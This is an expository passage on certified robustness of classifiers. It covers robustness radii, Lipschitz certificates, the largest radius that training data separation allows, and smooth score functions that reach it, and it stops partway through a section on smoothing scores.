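# Certified robustness of classifiers: the largest provable robustness radius achievable

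## What a robustness radius is and what it means to certify one

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove that no small change to a given input would alter a given classifier's answer. Each proof holds for changes up to a certain size, called the radius. The largest provable radius depends on the classifier, the method of proof and the data.

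Researchers study certified robustness because ordinary classifiers fail under changes to their input that nobody would notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda and gave it to GoogLeNet, a neural network for recognizing images. They moved the numbers that make up the image up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same, but the network now classified it as a gibbon with high confidence, as OpenAI recounts in its description of the experiment. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called an adversarial perturbation.

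The steps do damage because of their direction. For each number in the image, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and moved it that way. In a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, d such steps of size ε shift the total by ε·m·d, where m is the average size of a weight. With enough input numbers, individually negligible steps add up to a large effect, whereas random steps mostly cancel. Newer systems are still vulnerable. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial models that handle both images and text describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

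### Distances, scores and margins

An input x is a list of d numbers, and a perturbation δ is another list of d numbers added to it. A norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The panda perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.007. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so if all of them change by 0.007, the ℓ2 norm is 0.007·√150,528, or about 2.7. A radius therefore means little unless the norm is given. Radii below are ℓ2 radii unless marked otherwise.

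Most classifiers compute a score for each class and output the class with the largest score. The *score function* F maps an input x to the list of scores, and f(x) is the class the classifier outputs. The *margin* M(x) is the difference between the largest and second-largest scores.

### Radii and error rates

The *robust radius* of a classifier at x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. A *certified radius* is a proved lower bound on the robust radius. An attack that changes the label with a perturbation of length t shows that the robust radius is at most t. A failed attack does not establish a lower bound, because a better attack may succeed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, describes a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it withstands the known attacks,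 and then stronger or better-tuned attacks weaken it.

Three more quantities describe a classifier over a whole population of inputs. *Robust error* at r is the probability that some perturbation of size at most r makes the classifier give a label other than the original input's correct label. *Boundary volume* at r is the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point the classifier labels differently, regardless of which label is correct. *Certified accuracy* at r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r.

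Lange and Vasilyan (2025) point out in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* that robust error is at most ordinary error plus boundary volume. This holds because, if a perturbation of x produces a wrong label, either the classifier was already wrong at x, or it was right at x and the perturbation changed its answer, in which case x lies near the boundary.

A classifier with a single input number shows how the quantities come apart. Let x be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let the correct label be 1 from 0.5 upwards and 0 below. The classifier has its threshold slightly wrong and answers 1 from 0.6 upwards. Its robust radius at x is |x − 0.6|. Suppose also that the available method of proof yields only half of that distance. At r = 0.03 the values are these:

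| Quantity | Inputs that count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Boundary volume | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Robust error | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Certified accuracy | below 0.50 and above 0.66 | 0.84 |

Robust error is less than the sum of the two rows above it because the inputs between 0.57 and 0.60 count in both. The classifier is correct and robust on 87% of inputs, but its certified accuracy is only 84%. The other 3% lie between 0.63 and 0.66, where the halved bound is too weak to prove robustness.

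### Stable is not the same as correct

At x = 0.55, the threshold classifier incorrectly outputs 0. Its robust radius there is 0.05 and its certified radius is 0.025. Both radii are valid, since a certificate proves that an output is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees only that it remains confidently wrong nearby. Proving correctness would require the true label at the time of use, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

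A classifier that gives the same answer to everything has an infinite robust radius at every input and a boundary volume of zero, but it is useless. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, observe that their training method drifts towards such constant functions if the required radius is too large. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct answers. Some definitions build correctness into the radius itself. For example, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, set the robust radius to zero wherever the classifier is wrong. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) instead reports both certified accuracy and the share of certified answers that are correct. A system that certifies very few inputs can score well on the latter, so that share cannot replace certified accuracy.

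Even when a classifier is correct at x, its robust radius can also include points it gets wrong. At x = 0.48, the correct label is 0, the classifier predicts 0, and the robust radius is 0.12. The point 0.55 is within that radius, and the classifier still predicts 0 there although the correct label is now 1. The definitions count this as robustness, so they make sense only for radii small enough that the original label should still be correct after the perturbation.

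### The Lipschitz certificate

The simplest certificate needs just one fact about the score function, namely how fast it can change. The *Lipschitz constant* L of F is the smallest number such that ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair of inputs. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that no perturbation shorter than

M(x) / (√2 · L)

can change the answer at x.

To prove this, let y be the answer at x, and suppose that after a perturbation δ some other class j scores at least as high as y. Let u be the amount by which y's score has fallen and v the amount by which j's score has risen. At x, y's score was at least M(x) higher than j's, so u + v ≥ M(x). For any two numbers, u + v ≤ √2·√(u² + v²). Here √(u² + v²) is the length of the change in two of the scores, which cannot exceed the length of the change in all of them, and that is at most L·‖δ‖₂. Therefore M(x) ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖₂, so ‖δ‖₂ ≥ M(x)/(√2·L),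 and y keeps the highest score under any shorter perturbation.

If we measure both inputs and scores in the ℓ∞ norm, the same argument with u + v ≤ 2·max(|u|, |v|) gives a radius of M(x)/(2L). *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the version for a general ℓp norm, where the factor of 2 becomes 2^(1−1/p).

The formula cannot be improved without further information. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, show that some function with Lipschitz constant L attains equality at every step, with the leading score falling by half the margin, the runner-up rising by the same amount, and the other scores unchanged. The threshold classifier is an example if its scores are (x − 0.6)/√2 for class 1 and −(x − 0.6)/√2 for class 0. Then L = 1, the margin is √2·|x − 0.6|, and the certified radius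 is |x − 0.6|, which equals the robust radius. Someone who knew only that L is at most 2 would certify half that radius, which could explain the weaker method in the table.

Judging robustness from a margin requires knowing L. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network has L = 1 by construction, and its certified radius is about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.24·√2, or about 0.34. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.24 spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers changes each by about 0.004, roughly one step of the 8-bit scale. The other network, a standard ResNet-56, has a much larger margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07, less than a third of the first network's certified radius. Its scores must therefore change at a rate of 100 or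 more per unit of distance.

Every standard feed-forward network without attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant L, but its value is unknown after ordinary training. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, which is usually much larger than L. The proof still requires an upper bound, because an underestimate of L would inflate the radius and invalidate the certificate.

### Certifying, verifying and being robust

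Brau and colleagues distinguish verification from certification. A *verifier* receives a classifier, an input and a radius r, and either proves that the classifier is robust at that input within r or returns "unknown". It is complete if it produces a counterexample whenever the classifier is not robust. In *certification*, the program receives no proposed radius and must return one greater than zero that is guaranteed to be safe for the given input. A complete verifier can serve as a certifier by bisection. One tests a radius, halves it after a counterexample, tries the midpoint of the remaining interval after a proof, and repeats to approximate the robust radius. The obstacle is computation time, since complete verification is NP-complete for common networks. The Lipschitz certificate needs only one run of the network. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of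 the input, gives guarantees that hold with a chosen probability.

Robustness and certifiability are independent properties. A network trained on heavily varied data may be hard to fool even if there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier's exact radius is easy to compute but may be tiny. If the classifier's score is w·x + b and the sign decides the class, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives the exact ℓ₂ radius as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. For ℓ∞, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights instead. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its error was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.25, so nearly every image had a radius below 0.25.

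A certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but a deployed certifier rounds them. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* therefore distinguishes the ideal radius from the one an implementation computes, which may be too large. Programming errors can be worse than rounding errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in a published certifier for Lipschitz-bounded networks. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of a handwritten-digit test set at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

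### What "largest" can refer to

"The largest certifiable radius" can mean any of three things. It can be the true robust radius of a fixed classifier at a fixed input, which no valid proof can exceed. It can be the largest radius that a fixed proof method can establish. Or it can be the largest radius that any classifier could have while still labelling a fixed data set correctly.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how far a provable radius can fall below the true one. For a network trained in the ordinary way, they estimated that their computed bound on L was 39.9 times the actual global Lipschitz constant. Using the local constant near each input would have increased the certified radius by another factor of 1.13, and the smallest perturbation an attack found was 1.82 times larger still. Together, these factors make that perturbation about 80 times as large as the certified radius. The attack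 may have missed smaller perturbations, so the true gap could be smaller. Most of the gap came from the loose bound on L, and very little from using a global constant.

The gap between a classifier's robustness radius and the largest radius the data permit can be just as wide. Suppose the inputs are d bits, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 only when every bit is 1. A classifier that answers 1 when the sum of the inputs exceeds d − ½ labels every input correctly. But at the all-ones input, lowering every coordinate by slightly more than 1/(2d) changes its answer, so its ℓ∞ radius there is only 1/(2d). A classifier that answers 1 when the smallest coordinate exceeds ½ also labels every input correctly, and its ℓ∞ radius is ½ at all of them.

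Zhang and colleagues prove that a radius of ½ is attainable, and optimal, for every data set of this Boolean kind, whatever the labels. They also prove a limit on the usual Lipschitz networks for the ℓ∞ norm, which alternate weighted sums of bounded size with a fixed function applied to each number separately. For any non-constant rule that depends only on how many bits are 1, there are data on which no such network, whatever its size, can certify a radius above 1/(2d). At d = 784, the number of pixels in a small greyscale image of a digit, this limit is about 0.0006, compared with the optimal 0.5.

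## How large a radius the training data allow

Every labelled data set limits how large a robust radius a classifier can have. The limit, R*, is half the separation, which is the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. No classifier that labels every training point correctly can have a robust radius above R* at every one of them, and a very simple classifier reaches R* at every one. Two different bit strings are always at ℓ∞ distance 1 from each other, so the optimal radius on Boolean data is ½.

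### The midpoint argument

Let a and b be the closest pair of training points with different labels, so that ‖a − b‖ = 2R*, and let m = (a + b)/2 be their midpoint, which lies at distance R* from both. Suppose a classifier labels a and b correctly and has a robust radius above R* at each. Because m is within the robust radius of both points, the classifier must give m both the label of a and the label of b. These labels differ, so no such classifier exists.

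The proof assumes only that the classifier gives each input a single label, so the limit holds however large the model is or however long it is trained. The proof also works in every norm, because halving a vector halves its length. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio*, prove the same limit for continuous two-class score functions and Euclidean distance. The score has opposite signs at a and b, so it must be zero somewhere on the segment between them, and that zero is within R* of a or b.

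A radius of exactly R* is still possible. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) defines robustness at radius ε as giving the same answer at every distance strictly less than ε, so m can then lie on the boundary without reducing either radius.

### Nearest neighbour reaches the limit

The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. Let Dᵢ be the distance from a training point xᵢ to the nearest training point with a different label. If xᵢ is moved a distance t < Dᵢ/2 to a new input z, the triangle inequality implies that z is at least Dᵢ − t away from every training point with a different label. This is more than Dᵢ/2, so xᵢ is closer to z than any of those points are. The training point closest to z therefore has the same label as xᵢ, and the classifier's answer does not change.

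Nearest neighbour guarantees each training point i a radius of Dᵢ/2, where Dᵢ is the distance to the nearest training point of a different class. Since no Dᵢ is smaller than 2R*, every training point has a radius of at least R*. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) also states this result.

The true radius can be larger than Dᵢ/2 if other points with the same label lie in between. On a line with class A at 0 and 3 and class B at 4, the guarantee at 0 is 2, but the predicted label changes only at 3.5. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compute the true radius. The inputs closest to each stored point form a convex polyhedron with at most n − 1 faces. The true radius is the smallest distance from xᵢ to the polyhedron of any point with a different label, and convex optimization can find each of these distances.

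*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a two-layer neural network whose units compute ℓ∞ distances can also represent this classifier, using a number of hidden units proportional to n. Dong and colleagues note that for two classes, the nearest-neighbour prediction is also the sign of a Lipschitz extension, a function of bounded slope that passes through the training labels.

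### Trading radius between points

A single radius for all points can waste robustness. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, illustrate this with two opposing groups of points that nearly touch and a third group far from any opponent. A radius small enough for the first two is needlessly small for the third. It is therefore worth asking which combinations of radii r₁, …, rₙ a classifier can have at once while labelling every training point correctly. The answer is those that satisfy

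rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ for every pair with different labels.

The condition is necessary because, if rᵢ + rⱼ is larger than ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, some point on the segment between xᵢ and xⱼ is closer than rᵢ to xᵢ and closer than rⱼ to xⱼ, so it would need both labels. (If one radius is zero, this point is the training point with that radius, which already has its own label.) The condition is also sufficient. If an input were closer than rᵢ to xᵢ and closer than rⱼ to xⱼ, the triangle inequality would make ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ smaller than rᵢ + rⱼ. The balls around points with different labels therefore do not overlap, and a classifier can give each ball the label of its centre and label the remaining space in any way.

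As a special case, the largest possible value of the smallest radius is R*. The two radii for the closest pair add up to at most 2R*, so at least one of them is no larger than R*. Setting every radius to R* satisfies all the conditions, so this bound can be reached.

Maximizing the sum of the radii instead is a linear program, since the sum and all the conditions, including rᵢ ≥ 0, are linear in the radii. It has n unknowns and one condition for each pair of points with different labels. The CIFAR-10 training set, with 50,000 images split evenly into 10 classes, gives about 1.1 billion such conditions.

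An example with four points in the plane shows how much the choice of goal matters. Let a = (0, 0) belong to class A, and let b₁ = (2, 0), b₂ = (0, 3) and b₃ = (−4, 0) belong to class B. The distances from a to the points in B are 2, 3 and 4, so R* = 1. A classifier that answers A inside a circle of radius t around a, and B outside it, has radius t at a and radii 2 − t, 3 − t and 4 − t at b₁, b₂ and b₃.

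| Choice of radii | a | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | Smallest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R* everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Circle with t = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Circle with t = 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

The four radii sum to at most 9. Adding the three conditions gives 3r_a + r₁ + r₂ + r₃ ≤ 9, so the sum is at most 9 − 2r_a. Reducing r_a by one unit lets the radius of each of its three opponents grow by one unit, so the program sets r_a to 0 and leaves a unprotected. If every point must have a radius of at least R*, the largest possible sum is 7.

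The circle with t = 1 matches or exceeds nearest neighbour at all four points. This is consistent with a theorem of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, which compares whole regions instead of radii. Their region around a training point contains every input closer to that point than to any opponent, and they prove that no equally accurate classifier can strictly enlarge all of these regions. The circle enlarges the regions around b₂ and b₃ by shrinking the one around a. For example, nearest neighbour classifies (0, 1.4) as A, while the circle classifies it as B.

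### Measured separations

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched for the nearest image of a different class to every training image in four data sets. These were CIFAR-10, MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from part of ImageNet, sorted into nine classes). The table gives ℓ∞ distances with pixel values between 0 and 1. The values for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few faulty images.

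| Data set | Separation | R* | Average of Dᵢ/2 | Radius used in tests | R* ÷ test radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.495 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.240 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.246 | 0.005 | 18 |

R* exceeds the test radius on all four data sets. Yang and colleagues describe the separations as three to seven times the test radii, but a classifier's robustness radius can be at most half the separation, so the margin between R* and the test radius on SVHN is much smaller than those ratios suggest. The average of Dᵢ/2 is more than twice R* on three of the data sets. A few unusually close pairs determine R*, and most images could have a far larger radius.

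Later measurements agree on CIFAR-10. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, combined the training and test images and found a separation of 0.211765, which is 54 steps of the 8-bit scale. R* is half of that, 27 steps, compared with 8 in the usual test. The midpoint argument still holds when pixel values are rounded, since there is a valid 8-bit image within 27 steps of both members of the closest pair.

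Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, obtained nearly the same values for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a separation of 0.369 for STL-10, a set of larger colour photographs. Their figure for Restricted ImageNet is 0.235 instead of 0.180. Between pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, they found an average separation of 0.309 and a maximum of 0.412.

### Duplicates and wrong labels

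Because R* is a minimum, one bad example can determine it. If the same image occurs twice with different labels, R* is zero and no classifier can label the whole training set correctly. A mislabelled image is nearly as harmful, because its label then differs from those of its close neighbours in its true class.

Both faults occur in practice. Yang and colleagues found one SVHN image that appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and a 5 labelled 1. Removing three of the 73,257 training images raised the separation from zero to 0.094. Restricted ImageNet contained three photographs that each appeared twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog. In Tiny ImageNet, *OCCAM* (2024) counted four duplicates with different labels among 40,000 training images.

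Classes can be much less clearly separated in tables of measurements and survey answers than in images. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports how many points must be removed from each of 13 such data sets before points from different classes are at least 0.00002 apart. Eight data sets needed no removals, three needed 3 to 17% of their points removed, and the other two needed 21% and 32% removed.

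One can also remove points deliberately to reach a radius r above R*. Consider a graph with an edge between any two points that have different labels and are closer than 2r. No classifier can be both correct and robust at radius r at both ends of an edge, so the task is to remove as few points as possible while removing at least one end of every edge. With two classes, this minimum equals the largest number of edges that share no endpoints, and a fast matching algorithm finds it. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* uses this method to prune training sets. With three or more classes the exact problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many points as necessary.

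In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) used the same matching to find the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve on 4,000 training images from two classes. Networks trained to resist attacks had higher error, and the gap grew with the ℓ2 radius, especially on CIFAR-10. Beyond a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, the networks' training no longer converged, although the classes were still far enough apart for a classifier to beat guessing.

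Random answers can improve on these limits when there are three classes. Suppose three equally likely points belong to three classes, and each pair shares some input within r of both, but no input is within r of all three. A deterministic classifier can be correct and robust at only one of the points. A classifier that picks at random between the two candidate labels on each shared input is right at least half the time for every point and perturbation. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows that this advantage disappears if a single input is within r of all three points, and the best guaranteed accuracy falls to one third. The paper computes the optimum for any data set with a linear program, which requires the probabilities of answering correctly to add up to at most 1 over each group of points that share an input within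 r.

### The choice of norm

R* has a different value in each norm, and the closest pair may also differ. In the ℓ2 norm, Park and colleagues measured a separation of 2.83 for CIFAR-10, so R* is about 1.41. An ℓ2 radius of 1.41 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.026, because a perturbation of that length may be spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of an image, changing each by 0.026. This is below the 0.031 used in the usual ℓ∞ test and far below the ℓ∞ limit of 0.106. Conversely, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.106 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.106, because a perturbation may change just one number. To reach the limit in a given norm, the nearest-neighbour classifier must measure distance in that norm.

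Current ℓ2 tests use radii well below 1.41. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 70.6% at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) and 42.5% at 108/255 (about 0.42). The data are separated well enough to allow 100% at such radii, as Leino observed when the best figure was about 60%, so crowded training data cannot explain the shortfall.

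The same reasoning applies when perturbations are measured by the number of pixels they change, although this count is not a norm. The closest two MNIST images with different labels differ in 44 pixels. Copying 22 of these pixels from one image into the other produces an image 22 changes away from both, so no classifier can withstand 22 changes at both.

Two images at distance zero in one norm are identical, so they are at distance zero in every norm. Yet Park and colleagues report a separation of zero for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms but 0.067 in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ figure presumably excludes the duplicates.

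### Why R* says nothing yet about new inputs

R* is computed from a finite set of points, and adding points can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the label changes at 0.5, the closest opposing pair in a training set of n points is the two points on either side of 0.5, which are about 2/n apart on average. R* is therefore about 1/n and tends to zero as the training set grows. Adding the 10,000 test images to the CIFAR-10 training set did not lower its separation, but images that nobody has collected could still include closer pairs.

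A large R* does not guarantee correct answers on new inputs. Nearest neighbour gives an input z the label of the nearest stored point. Let s be the distance from z to that point, and u the distance from z to the nearest stored point with a different label. Moving z by t raises s by at most t and lowers u by at most t, so the answer is certified within a radius of (u − s)/2, whether or not it is correct.

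Nearest neighbour with ℓ∞ distance reaches the largest possible common ℓ∞ radius on the training set, but Park and colleagues found that it labels only 18% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With ℓ2 distance it labels 35% correctly. It makes so many mistakes because images of the same class can be very far apart. Park and colleagues prove that nearest neighbour makes no mistakes if every distance within a class is smaller than every distance between classes. In CIFAR-10, the largest ℓ2 distance within a class is about 52, while the separation between classes is 2.8.

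They conclude that a conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the pixel representation, contrary to Yang and colleagues. But they measured only nearest-neighbour classifiers. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinarily trained network labelled 93.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly from the same pixels. The low accuracy of nearest neighbour therefore shows that separation alone is not enough for good predictions, but not that pixels lack the necessary information.

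Yang and colleagues also measured the separation of CIFAR-10 after replacing its labels with random ones. It fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which still gives an R* of 0.0625, twice the usual test radius. Nearest neighbour would be correct and robust at the usual radius on every randomly labelled training image, but no classifier can predict random labels on new images better than chance.

R* is also an unreliable guide to how much noise to add in training. Siedel and colleagues added different amounts of uniform random noise to the training data. On CIFAR-10, noise of up to 0.01, a tenth of R*, gave the best accuracy on clean images. On a data set with two input features, the best noise level was 0.007, well above its R* of 0.004.

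A network can be both accurate and robust on the available test images. Yang and colleagues trained one on the CIFAR-10 test set as well as the training set, and it labelled every test image correctly and withstood their attack at radius 0.031 on 99.99% of them. The best network in their main comparison, trained without the test images, withstood the attack on 48.6%. These figures come from attacks, so they are not certified, but the contrast shows that much of the difficulty lies in learning from examples. For any number of training examples, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of distributions for which perfectly robust classifiers exist and accurate ones are easy to learn, but on which every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy.

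## Smooth classifiers that reach the limit

The nearest-neighbour classifier reaches R*, but it outputs only labels, and the Lipschitz certificate requires a score function that changes at a bounded rate. This section calls a classifier with such a score smooth, even if the score is not differentiable. If R* is above zero, some smooth classifier has a certified radius of R* at the closest pair and at least R* at every other training point. If the score must also be differentiable, the provable radius may shrink by an arbitrarily small amount, but a proof that uses curvature instead of slope avoids that loss.

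### A score made from two distances

With two classes, positive and negative, a single score F is enough, and its sign decides the class. If F has Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation shorter than |F(x)|/L can change the sign, so |F(x)|/L is a certified radius. Let D₊(x) be the distance from x to the nearest positive training point and D₋(x) the distance to the nearest negative one, and define

F(x) = ½ (D₋(x) − D₊(x)).

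Moving x by t changes each of the two distances by at most t, so F also changes by at most t, and L is at most 1. The sign of F gives the nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction, and |F(x)| is the radius already derived for that classifier. This radius is Dᵢ/2 at a training point, so it equals R* at the closest pair.

von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, developed the general theory of such classifiers, in which the inverse of the Lipschitz constant acts as the margin. They also include the support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap.

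A slope bound can also certify unequal radii. If the radii satisfy rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ for every pair of points with different labels, then the score F(x) = maxᵢ (rᵢ − ‖x − xᵢ‖), with the maximum taken over the positive points xᵢ, has slope at most 1. It is at least rᵢ at each positive point xᵢ and at most −rⱼ at each negative point xⱼ. So the Lipschitz certificate can prove every combination of radii that a classifier can have on the training set. In the earlier example with four points in the plane, the formula gives t − ‖x‖, which is the circle classifier.

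### The McShane–Whitney extension theorem

These scores are instances of a theorem about filling in a function from a few known values. Suppose a function has the value yᵢ at each training point xᵢ, and |yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ L·‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ for every pair. The McShane–Whitney theorem, which Dong and colleagues apply to classification, provides functions on the whole space that take these values and have Lipschitz constant L. The largest and the smallest of them are

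U(x) = minᵢ (yᵢ + L·‖x − xᵢ‖) and V(x) = maxᵢ (yᵢ − L·‖x − xᵢ‖).

U equals yⱼ at xⱼ, because the term for xⱼ equals yⱼ there and the condition on the values makes every other term at least yⱼ. U has slope at most L because it is a minimum of functions with slope at most L. No other extension with slope at most L can exceed U, because its value at x is at most yᵢ + L·‖x − xᵢ‖ for every i.

For classification, set yᵢ to R* at positive points and −R* at negative ones. Opponents are at least 2R* apart, so L = 1 is enough, and every extension with L = 1 certifies R* at every training point. *Integrating Lipschitz Extensions and Probabilistic Modelling for Metric Space Classification* (2026) proves a result equivalent to saying that the average of U and V is the score F from above, cut off at R* and −R*. The cut-off lowers the certificate of a training point far from its opponents from Dᵢ/2 to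 R*.

The extensions do not all define the same classifier. U is negative only within R* of a negative training point, and V is positive only within R* of a positive one, so they disagree everywhere outside these balls. *Integrating Lipschitz Extensions and Probabilistic Modelling for Metric Space Classification* also shows that, apart from the training points, all extensions with the smallest possible slope must agree exactly where D₊(x) + D₋(x) = 2R*. In Euclidean space, these inputs form the straight segments that join closest pairs. The score must fall from R* to −R* over each segment's length of 2R*, so it falls at the maximum permitted rate throughout.

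### Signed distance

In the earlier example with class A at 0 and 3 and class B at 4, F certifies a radius of only 2 at the input 0, although the robust radius there is 3.5. This is because F stays at ½ from 1.5 to 3, where the distances to the two classes shrink at the same rate.

Scoring the same classifier by its signed distance function removes the shortfall. For a two-class classifier, this function is the distance from x to the nearest input with the other answer, taken as positive where the classifier answers positive and negative where it answers negative. Its absolute value is the robust radius by definition. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) shows that the function is 1-Lipschitz and that its sign recovers the classifier, provided that inputs exactly on the boundary count as positive. The Lipschitz certificate therefore equals the robust radius at every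 input.

We prove the slope bound in two cases. If x and x′ have the same answer, we compare their distances to one fixed set, which differ by at most ‖x − x′‖. If the answers differ, the segment from x to x′ crosses the boundary at some point p. The robust radius is at most ‖x − p‖ at x and at most ‖p − x′‖ at x′, so their sum is at most ‖x − x′‖.

Brau and colleagues distinguish this score from other 1-Lipschitz scores by its gradient, which has length exactly 1 almost everywhere. The gradient of a general 1-Lipschitz score may be shorter, and where it is, the score's magnitude can be less than the distance to the boundary. Conversely, a smooth score that is zero on the boundary and has a gradient of length 1 in a region around it equals the signed distance near the boundary. Researchers have built networks with this property, which they call signed distance classifiers.

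Any classifier therefore has a perfectly informative score, but a poor classifier remains poor. The signed distance reveals the robust radius without enlarging it.

### Several classes and the factor √2

With more than two classes, give class i the score

Fᵢ(x) = max(0, R* − Dᵢ(x)),

where Dᵢ(x) now stands for the distance from x to the nearest training point of class i. At a training point of class y, the score of y is R*. Every other class is at least 2R* away and scores zero, so the margin is R*.

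Balls of radius R* around points of different classes do not overlap, so at most one score is positive at any input. The whole list of scores therefore has Lipschitz constant 1. The generic certificate M(x)/(√2·L) is then only R*/√2, about 71% of the limit. For CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, it would prove a radius of 1.00, while the limit is 1.41.

The lost factor comes from the proof, not the classifier. The generic argument allows the leading score to fall and another to rise at the same time, each by 1/√2 per unit of distance. Here the second score cannot start to rise until the first has reached zero, which allows a direct bound on the slope of each difference Fᵢ − Fⱼ. If class i has the positive score at x and class j has it at x′, the difference changes by Fᵢ(x) + Fⱼ(x′), which equals 2R* − Dᵢ(x) − Dⱼ(x′). A path from class i to class j through x and x′ has length at least 2R*, so this change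 is at most ‖x − x′‖. In the remaining cases only one distance matters, and the same bound holds. Every difference therefore has slope at most 1, so a margin of R* certifies the full radius R*.

Leino uses the same calculation to prove a more general theorem. For any classifier defined by a Lipschitz score function, the predicted class's score can be replaced by the distance to the decision boundary and all other scores by zero. The predictions stay the same, every pairwise difference between scores is 1-Lipschitz, and the certificate equals the robust radius at every input. If the classes in a dataset are at least 2r apart, some score function therefore gives 100% certified accuracy at radius r on that dataset. Using a single global slope bound does not reduce the achievable certified radius if the designer is free to choose the score function.

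### Asking for derivatives

Scores made from distances have corners. For example, suppose a positive point lies at 0 on a line and negative points lie at −2 and 2, so that R* = 1. Between −2 and 2 the score F is 1 − |x|, which has no derivative at 0.

Averaging removes the corners. Choose a width η > 0 and a weight function w that is nonnegative, integrates to 1 and vanishes at distances of η or more from the origin, and let

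F_η(x) = ∫ w(t) F(x − t) dt.

If w is infinitely differentiable, so is F_η, because the derivatives can act on w instead of F. One such weight is proportional to exp(−1/(1 − ‖t‖²/η²)) inside the ball of radius η and zero outside it. Equal weights jump to zero at the edge of the ball, so the average they give generally lacks a second derivative somewhere.

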